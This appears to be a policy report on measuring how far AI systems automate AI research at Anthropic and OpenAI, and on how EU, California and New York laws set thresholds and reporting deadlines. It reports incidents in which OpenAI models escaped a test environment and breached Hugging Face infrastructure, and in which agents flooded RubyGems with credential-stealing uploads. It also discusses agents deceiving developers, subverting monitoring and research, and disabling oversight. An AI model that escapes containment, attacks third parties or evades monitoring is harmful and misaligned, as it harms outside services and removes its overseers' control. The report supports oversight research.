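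That judgment could decide a legal case. If the total pace is 2.0 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a simple split puts the pace due to AI at 1.8. The company would then meet a twofold trigger if it counted all acceleration, but not if it counted only AI's part. An authority that required the index's whole interval to be above two could not have acted in either case, because the lower end was 1.5.

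The choice of baseline matters about as much. METR compared the recent pace with a 19-month average, and it acknowledged that a slow stretch before late 2025 might make the later increase look larger than it is. Anthropic's policy instead measures against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% above METR's average (an invented figure), a doubling by METR's measure would be only a 1.67-fold increase by the policy's, and Anthropic would not have reached the threshold that Cotra believes it has crossed.

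Evaluators can measure a new model's abilities within weeks, but they may need most of a year to establish that the pace of progress has changed, however quickly they work. If the pace had been rising steadily throughout the year to October 2026, the average for that year would match the pace in about April, six months earlier. A sudden change at the start of the year would not cause this lag, but evaluators would still need several new models to distinguish it from one unusually good release.

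The assessment was faster than the randomized studies. It took 12 weeks from first access to publication, while the biology trial took 34 weeks from its first session to publication. The assessment also covered a whole company's progress instead of a few tasks. But readers can check much less of it, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and, as METR notes, redacted most of the key evidence. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

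Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers' work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. A regulator with a legal right to the data would not have to worry about losing access, and could act on evidence that the public never sees.

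Anthropic's August risk report shows how much such access can change an outsider's assessment. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company plausibly exceeded two overall. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public version was out by 14 August, and METR's account followed on 5 November. During those 12 weeks, an official who had only the public version would have placed Anthropic below a twofold trigger, although the company had acknowledged in the private version that it might already be above it.

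## Developers' own measurements of research automation

AI companies can consult the records that METR had to request at any time. Their logs show how long agents run, who wrote each line of code and what computing power is used for. The companies can measure these things without volunteers or new test tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI each published such figures in 2026.

### Anthropic's automation index

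Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The index is the closest published equivalent to the share of work in the imagined statute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the release on 17 September 2026, five days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. The company said it wanted to narrow the gap between what AI developers know and what the public knows.

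The index grades research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where no AI takes part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. In between, AI assists, then collaborates, then leads. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

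Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 groups, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the grades. Employees checked the results. Claude's grade matched an employee's exactly 59% of the time, while pairs of employees matched each other 35% of the time. This is weak evidence that Claude grades well, because a grader who always gives the most common answer will usually agree with individuals more often than they agree among themselves. The employees' low agreement also leaves no firm human standard to test Claude against.

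In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the measured work at Anthropic, at least collaborated on more than 90%, and had full autonomy over none. A statute that applied when AI "does half of the research work" would therefore need to specify which level of AI involvement counts. In August, Anthropic was far above that threshold if collaboration counts, about halfway to it if only leading counts, and at zero if only full autonomy counts.

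Accounts of the index differ on when the rise began. IT之家 puts the share that Claude led at less than 1% in February, while others date a figure of about 1% to March. Both can be true, since the share could have risen slightly between the two months. Counting from February rather than March lowers the average rise from five percentage points a month to a little over four. An annual report with a February reading would have shown almost nothing, and the next would not have been due until six months after August.

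Part of the steepness may come from the scale's categories. Most of Anthropic's research tasks already involved collaboration, so a modest improvement in the models could have moved many of them into "leads" at about the same time.

Grading errors matter more near a legal threshold. If p is the true share of AI-led work, m the fraction of it that the grader rates too low, and f the fraction of other work that the grader rates too high, then

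measured share = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose m is 20% and f is 10% (both invented). A measured 26% then corresponds to a true share of about 23%, so the index slightly overstates automation. At higher shares, it understates automation. The index would not reach 50% until the true share was 57%, a delay of about six weeks if the true share rises five points a month.

The index would also rise, with no change in the work, if Anthropic moved to a newer Claude model that graded more generously. A task list from July 2026 will omit kinds of research that staff take up later. An authority that relied on such an index would probably want to keep the same grader and list for a while and, whenever either changed, take one reading with both the old and new versions.

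The August reading still appears to be the latest. Anthropic's newest disclosure, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), came out on 4 December and reports a different quantity. In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, who had published the same trend for OpenAI's models in November. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

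Pretraining loss is easy to track because companies already compute it during training. But it measures the model, not how the company made it, so it can't be used to tell whether people or AI agents did the research. It also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to write code, among other things. A model could therefore become a better researcher with no change in its pretraining loss.

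### Agent hours at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI reported on 6 September that, by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the human total, so the ratio more than tripled in about 11 weeks.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* gives the ratio as 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, including the hours of subagents, which are started by other agents. Running time is a poor measure of work done. If a new model finishes the same jobs in half the time, the ratio halves even though automation has not fallen. If a researcher runs four agents instead of one on a problem and keeps the best answer, the ratio quadruples for a single result.

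Agent use was also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI processing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, so a few heavy users can greatly raise the total. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of research activity and found that every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction.

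*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar ratio for the whole of Anthropic. By August, interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the same study. That is about six times OpenAI's figure for its own researchers.

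Anthropic may really have used agents that much more, but the different definitions could explain much of the gap. According to the Korean summary, about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person to respond. If the 19 hours included the same share of waiting, they would contain fewer than four hours of work, which is close to OpenAI's ratio. A legal trigger of ten agent-hours per human hour could therefore apply to Anthropic and not OpenAI solely because their definitions differ.

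Wilmers and colleagues also compared the output of 192 engineers who had taken up agents with that of 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code after they started using agents, and staff later deleted or reversed AI-written code no more often than human-written code. However, the engineers decided for themselves when to adopt agents, so, unlike in a randomized study, other differences between the groups may explain some of the increase.

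### Success rates and how often people step in

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group still involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which would inflate the success rates if those tasks failed more often than the rest.

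Anthropic had published a comparable figure in early June. *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counted a session as successful only if a Claude judge found that the agent had clearly done the job without needing corrections. Many of the longer tasks that OpenAI counted as successes could have failed under that rule. The difference matters for a law because an agent that needs one correction an hour still needs someone to watch it.

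### Code and research judgment at Anthropic

The June paper also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's release in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they were counting scripts and experimental code. The two figures cover about the same period, so whether Anthropic had met a legal trigger of 85% could depend on which code was counted.

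In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR had similar doubts about an earlier survey of the company's staff, because it found the questions too coarse and its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

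Some of Anthropic's measurements resemble capability tests. With each new model, the company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

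Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic selected 129 moments from research sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

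With 129 moments, the 13-point improvement has a margin of error of about 12 points if the two results are treated as independent. The models faced the same moments, so the real uncertainty may be smaller. A bigger limitation is that Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human had done badly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If, hypothetically, one decision in ten were a detour and the rest were strong, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion about 24% of the time.

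In another demonstration, agents ran a whole safety research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents working in parallel and sharing their findings on a forum. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

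### From measurement to publication

These disclosures give some idea of how long a willing company takes to turn its records into a public figure:

| Figure | Period measured | Published | Time from end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code (Anthropic) | May 2026 | Early June | Days |
| Next-step judgment (Anthropic) | Models up to April 2026 | Early June | About 5 weeks |
| Staff poll (Anthropic) | March 2026 | Early June | About 9 weeks |
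| Agent-workdays (OpenAI) | Mid-August 2026 | 6 September | About 3 weeks |
| Success rates (OpenAI) | January–July 2026 | 6 September | 37 days |
| Automation index (Anthropic) | August 2026 | 17 September | 17 days |
| Use of computing power (Anthropic) | 13–20 July 2026 | 17 September | 59 days |
| Agent-hours (Wilmers and colleagues) | August 2026 | 16 October | 46 days |

Measurement and filing therefore took at most nine weeks, and often far less, so the 30 days that the imagined developer spends on them look realistic. A private report would probably take less time than these intervals suggest, because a public one also requires charts, explanations and decisions about what to keep secret.

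The companies chose when to measure, though, and neither reports these figures on a fixed schedule. The table also leaves out the time until the next measurement. Anthropic had apparently not updated its index by 4 December, 78 days after introducing it. OpenAI says that it will keep publishing its progress and that the law should require companies to track such progress publicly.

### How often a company could read each metric

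Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026, which cover oversight and the pace of progress as well as the extent of automation. The work that each one requires suggests roughly how often a company could produce a new reading:

| Likely interval | Metrics | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| A week or less | How researchers spend their time; incidents in which AI subverts research; distribution of computing power; lists of what AI may do without approval | Software can log most of the data once the company has built the tools |
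| A few weeks | AI performance on research tasks; misalignment tests; trials of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage | Testers repeat the work for each new model |
| A month or a quarter | Staff surveys; AI use in high-stakes decisions; researcher headcount and performance; computing as a share of research spending | Staff tire of surveys, major decisions are infrequent, and accounts close on a calendar |
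| Several months or more | Experiments that compare humans, AI and mixed teams; gains in computing efficiency; later checks for defects in AI-made work | Recruitment is slow, efficiency is a year-on-year comparison, and defects take time to appear |

The companies already track some of these metrics weekly. According to IT之家, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks and passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. OpenAI can track its use of computing power weekly. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the next week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power.

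That last figure is a concern for anyone drafting a designation. If a duty covers one named model, the company can move its experiments to another within days, and much of the research may continue.

An authority that watched total headcount would notice automation late. A company hires some people every month and keeps most of its existing staff, so the make-up of its workforce changes long after the work does. The Korean summary of Anthropic's employment study reports that the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, while the junior share of all technical staff fell only from 21% to 14%.

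The quickest metrics mostly record activity. An increase in the computing power used by internal agents may reflect faster research or wasteful jobs run by staff. Gains in computing efficiency are much better evidence of whether progress has sped up, but they take the longest to establish. A law could use the fast metrics to start an inquiry and the slow ones to confirm the result, but if it imposed a duty only after confirmation, it would lose most of the time saved by the fast metrics.

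Secrecy also affects who could use the fast figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for computing use, subversion incidents, high-stakes decisions and the capital share of spending, possibly as industry-wide totals. These totals would protect each company's secrets, but governments could not tell from them which company had crossed a threshold.

### Thresholds that the companies set themselves

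OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have voluntary safety frameworks with thresholds for automated research. When a company reaches a threshold, it is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for a model that helps researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. The "Critical" threshold is either an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist or a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of such an improvement is going from its o1 model to o3 in about four weeks.

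The threshold can't be met until acceleration has lasted "several" months. If that means three, a company that produced a new generation every four weeks would have finished about three of them by then. The delay prevents one lucky release from counting as a lasting change. The alternative condition, a superhuman research agent, has no waiting period, but someone would have to decide what counts as superhuman.

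The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for acceleration and automation. The first is for AI whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The second is for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Neither level has a minimum duration. Both companies' texts are more than a year old, and frameworks of this kind change often.

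Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace has no minimum duration. An expected doubling is enough, so the threshold can apply based on a forecast alone.

None of these thresholds is a share of tasks. Anthropic's threshold concerns pace, so even publishing its index every week would not show whether the company had met it. Similarly, OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays would not show whether a model was equivalent to a mid-career engineer.

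### From a share of tasks to a speed

Suppose that shares of tasks are also shares of the time the work used to take. AI leads 26% of the work and makes it ten times as fast, collaborates on another 64%, and leaves the last 10% unchanged. If collaboration doubles the speed, the whole takes

0.26/10 + 0.64/2 + 0.10 ≈ 0.45

of the old time, so research runs about 2.2 times as fast. If collaboration makes work only 1.2 times as fast, the total is 0.66 of the old time and the speed-up is about 1.5. The same index reading fits both cases, and a twofold trigger would apply in only one of them. The speeds are invented, but Anthropic's index does not supply them.

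Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that tasks are done one after another and that nothing else delays them. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code, and that staff had more ideas than they could pursue. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly.

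The figures also come from companies with a stake in them. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks comes from the developers. A high figure is good for a developer's business. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about the company's business, uses the 3.1 agent-workdays to illustrate how much more work becomes worth doing. If the same number triggered legal duties, OpenAI would have a reason to keep it low.

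Without falsifying anything, a company near a trigger for AI-led work could ask its staff to approve each agent's plan before the work began. Some tasks might then be graded "collaborates" instead of "leads", even if people approved every plan within seconds and research went on as fast as before. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its metrics from inside the company. To detect such a change, they would need both the grades and the underlying task records, including how long each person spent on the approval.

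## Duties and deadlines in enacted laws

The main laws on advanced AI are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They regulate developers of the most capable models, but a measured degree of research automation does not yet trigger any duties under them, even if the company publishes the figures. The duties depend on the computing power used for training, the company's revenue, the release of a model and, in the EU, designation.

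Training compute is an easy measure to apply because developers plan large training runs in advance and can count the operations. But it indicates little about whether people or AI do the research. SB 53, for example, counts the operations used to train and modify a model, but not those that agents use to write code or analyse experiments. A company could raise the AI share of its research from 1% to 100% while using the same model, and its legal position would not change.

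### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, apply to those "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on numbers. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs* that the developer of a model above this threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

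Under Article 52 of the Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. The two-week period can therefore start before training ends.

Designation is the closest the Act comes to a capability trigger. Annex XIII lists factors for the Commission to weigh, including a model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and both matter for research automation. But these factors describe the model rather than how a company uses it, and a company would not meet any condition in the Act by handing half of its research to AI agents.

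These rules require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a study of how AI laws treat models that companies use internally. The Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, so for a year no authority could make developers comply.

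Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, the Code binds neither companies nor courts, but the Commission has said that its enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the Code.

The Code treats the ability to automate AI research and development as something to consider in a risk assessment. An appendix lists it among the model capabilities that can be a source of systemic risk, but no particular level of that ability triggers a duty. Signatories define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk to accept, so two developers with equally automated research could reach different conclusions about the safeguards they need.

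A signatory must give the AI Office a detailed Model Report when it places a model on the EU market. It must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because the model has gained access to more tools or runs with more computing power. This requirement could catch changes that a fixed reporting schedule would miss, such as a decision to let agents launch training runs. But the developer has to update the report only when it has reason to believe the changes have materially undermined its earlier safety justification. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer could regard each of many small changes as immaterial, even if they added up to a large one.

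Under the Code, signatories also review their overall safety framework at least every 12 months and, with some exceptions, update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), which gave developers 94 days to prepare.

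California's SB 53, whose full text is in the AGORA archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power. It does not have to reach the total first, and no official has to designate it, so this part of the law has practically no recognition lag.

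A second condition does lag, because most of the important duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. If a frontier developer's revenue for the year passed $500 million for the first time in March 2027, the additional duties would start on 1 January 2028, nine months later. The delay no longer matters for the companies furthest ahead, which passed that mark years ago.

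Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and review it at least once a year.

The Act does not mention the automation of AI research. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Automated research could lead to a model evading control, for example if agents with broad permissions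 tampered with the systems that monitor them. A developer must describe in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, so a careful developer would cover research agents there.

SB 53 can also make a voluntary promise in a company's framework legally binding. Suppose the framework commits the company to stronger security once AI has doubled the pace of its research. If the company reached that point and didn't strengthen its security, the Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This is the closest California law comes to a duty triggered by research automation, but the company writes the condition and judges when it has been met.

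The company can also rewrite the condition. After a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer about to reach its own threshold could raise it, and the public might not find out for a month. The developer might also argue that a threshold for the pace of research is unrelated to catastrophic risk as the Act defines it, and keep the threshold in a separate policy that the Act does not enforce.

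Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risks created by their internal use of models. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. A six-month schedule would double the average wait for the next summary.

In separate pieces on the Act, LawAI describes two effects of the word "any." A developer has to report every assessment of this kind that it makes, even if its framework did not require it. But the Act does not prescribe how thorough an assessment must be, so a developer can limit what the state learns by examining internal use less closely. LawAI suggests that companies include the approximate share of computing power that goes to AI-assisted research and any evidence that development has sped up, although the Act requires neither.

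The Act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Any revision has to go through the Legislature.

In making its recommendations, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute meets the first two criteria fairly well. The measured share of a company's research that is automated would do badly on all three, since the company can't know the share before the work is done, graders disagree about individual tasks, and the evidence is in the company's private records. The department could still recommend a trigger based on that share, but the criteria favour compute.

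California's rules are still changing. In September 2026 the governor signed legislation on certifying independent organizations to review AI models for safety risks, according to *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). On 18 November the state announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

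### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version was to apply 90 days after it became law, on about 19 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), changed that date to 1 January 2027, which increased the time between the governor's first signature and the start of the duties from 90 days to 378.

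A late start of this kind lengthens the recognition lag only for companies that meet the trigger before the law takes effect, but these may be the companies that matter most when automation is fast.

The amended Act has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and imposes similar duties, but it applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It does not mention research automation either.

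New York gives its officials more control than California does. A large developer in New York needs the agreement of the responsible state office to report on internal use less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to inform the authority. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years or when the information changes materially. As Kwon and Casper note, this registration identifies the developers but not the systems they run internally.

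The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements when it makes regulations. It could use this power to require figures on research automation fairly quickly, because it would not need a new statute. It would still have to write the regulation, and a requirement to report figures would not by itself require audits or limit what a company does.

New York opened registration on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week after registration opened. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

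Illinois has joined California and New York in regulating frontier AI. Its law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often automate research with models they have not released, and the laws in California and New York partly cover this internal use. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its staff use. The safety framework, quarterly summaries and incident reports do extend to internal use.

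In the earlier invented example, staff start using a model on 2 March and the company releases it on 1 June, when the public report is due. If the company assesses the risks of internal use in March and reports at the end of each quarter, the state gets a summary on 31 March, two months before the public report. If it makes no such assessment, it has nothing to summarize.

The summary can also be out of date by the time it arrives. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January and spends February fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but the two state laws don't require the company to disclose this between reports unless the changes are substantial under the company's own criteria.

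Both laws also require the framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which Kwon and Casper consider a critical ambiguity because the word could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how far the company relies on the results. The practical effect is probably limited, since the duty to send quarterly summaries applies to internal use whether or not it is extensive.

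Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company keeps for internal use. On a literal reading it does not, because it applies only to general-purpose models that a provider places on the EU market.

Kwon and Casper set out the case for reading the Act more broadly. The Act treats an AI system as "put into service" when a provider supplies it for the provider's own use. According to Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A research agent is a model combined with tools, permissions and access to the company's infrastructure, so it seems to be such a system.

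However, the same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The dispute then depends on whether automated research is "essential" to the models that the company sells. The case for calling it essential grows stronger as agents do more of the work. A company could continue its research without agents that only tidy up code, but it would be hard to call agents inessential if they wrote most of the code for its next commercial model.

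The Act also exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover agents that help build commercial models, though it would cover something like a model made only for safety experiments. Another exemption covers research and testing before a model reaches the market or enters service. In their view, it does not cover agents that are already doing a company's daily work.

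LawAI is more cautious and says it is uncertain whether the Act applies to purely internal models. It reports another argument, that a model meant for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even though enforcement cannot begin until launch. That argument would cover most flagship models, but not one the company intended to keep for its own research.

Kwon and Casper's broader reading is also limited by location, since it concerns systems used in the EU and a developer could run its research agents entirely in the United States. Even for a model the Act covers, the AI Office would receive little information if the company never released it, because the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. Until then, the office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

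### What counts as a reportable incident

A breach in July 2026 showed that the duty to report incidents is uncertain. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI, about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI made the breach public and reported it to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the law required a report.

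The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models. Of these harms, only harm to property could plausibly apply to Hugging Face, and LawAI notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects.

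The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both fill the gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the duty is meant to inform the regulator about dangerous events. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court could reject them.

The breach also raised the question of whether companies must report incidents involving internal models. An internal OpenAI model, which the company did not intend to release, did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the more natural basis for a report to the EU, and that report would have to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

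In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident, and LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. The event must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI concludes that the Hugging Face breach probably did not meet California's definition.

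SB 53 became narrower late in its passage. An analysis by the California Legislature lists changes that limited some incident categories to events that actually cause harm, removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In September 2026 the governor moved to widen the law. LawAI reports that Executive Order N-9-26 calls for a new definition that would cover losses of control like the one at OpenAI. The order asks for recommendations, so the old definition still applies.

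The deception category matters most for a company with highly automated research. Research agents that disable their monitoring or falsify their records would meet the first half of its definition, but the reporting deadline starts only if the developer decides that the event materially increased catastrophic risk.

Reporting deadlines vary widely by jurisdiction. Suppose a developer learns on 1 June that its model has carried out a serious cyberattack, and the event must be reported in all three jurisdictions. New York's 72 hours end on 4 June. The Code of Practice allows five days for a cybersecurity breach, so the EU report is due by 6 June. California allows 15 days, until 16 June. New York has the shortest deadline, but it covers the same kinds of incident as California because the two states share a definition.

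### How a compute threshold ages

The EU chose its threshold of 10^25 operations in 2023, when few models came near it. On 9 April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, so the Act itself is not causing the delay. Bertuzzi describes a tension between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules.

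As chips become cheaper and more plentiful, ordinary models cross a fixed threshold, so a rule meant for a handful of the most advanced models applies to many others. Better methods also produce capable models that fall below the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs and can reach powerful capabilities with a fraction of the usual computing power. They also warn that developers might stop training just short of the threshold to avoid regulation.

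The original RAISE Act addressed part of this problem by covering models distilled from larger ones. The amended version has no such provision.

SB 53 requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI expects models below that threshold to surpass today's most capable models soon. It is unclear from public information whether the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face breach exceeded the threshold.

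Research automation could speed up the ageing. Suppose better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three every year (an invented rate). After t years, a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations today would need only

10^26 ÷ 3^t.

The requirement falls tenfold, from California's threshold to the EU's, in about 2.1 years. If automated research doubled the pace of these improvements, the same fall would take just over one year. A yearly review like California's would then happen about once for every tenfold drop, not counting the time a legislature needs to act on it.

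A trigger based on the share of research work that is automated would not become outdated as training gets cheaper, because cheaper training does not change that share. It would become outdated in other ways, as new kinds of research task appear and the models that grade them change.

### The deadlines side by side

The table gives the main deadlines in the three regimes. The EU's fixed intervals for frameworks, Model Reports and incidents come from the Code of Practice and apply to companies that have signed it.

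| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 2 August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation | More than 10^26 training operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California, for models with a link to New York |
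| Notice to the authority | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it | None | Disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model; renewal every two years |
| Report at release | Model Report by the time the model goes on the market | Transparency report before or at release | Transparency report before or at release |
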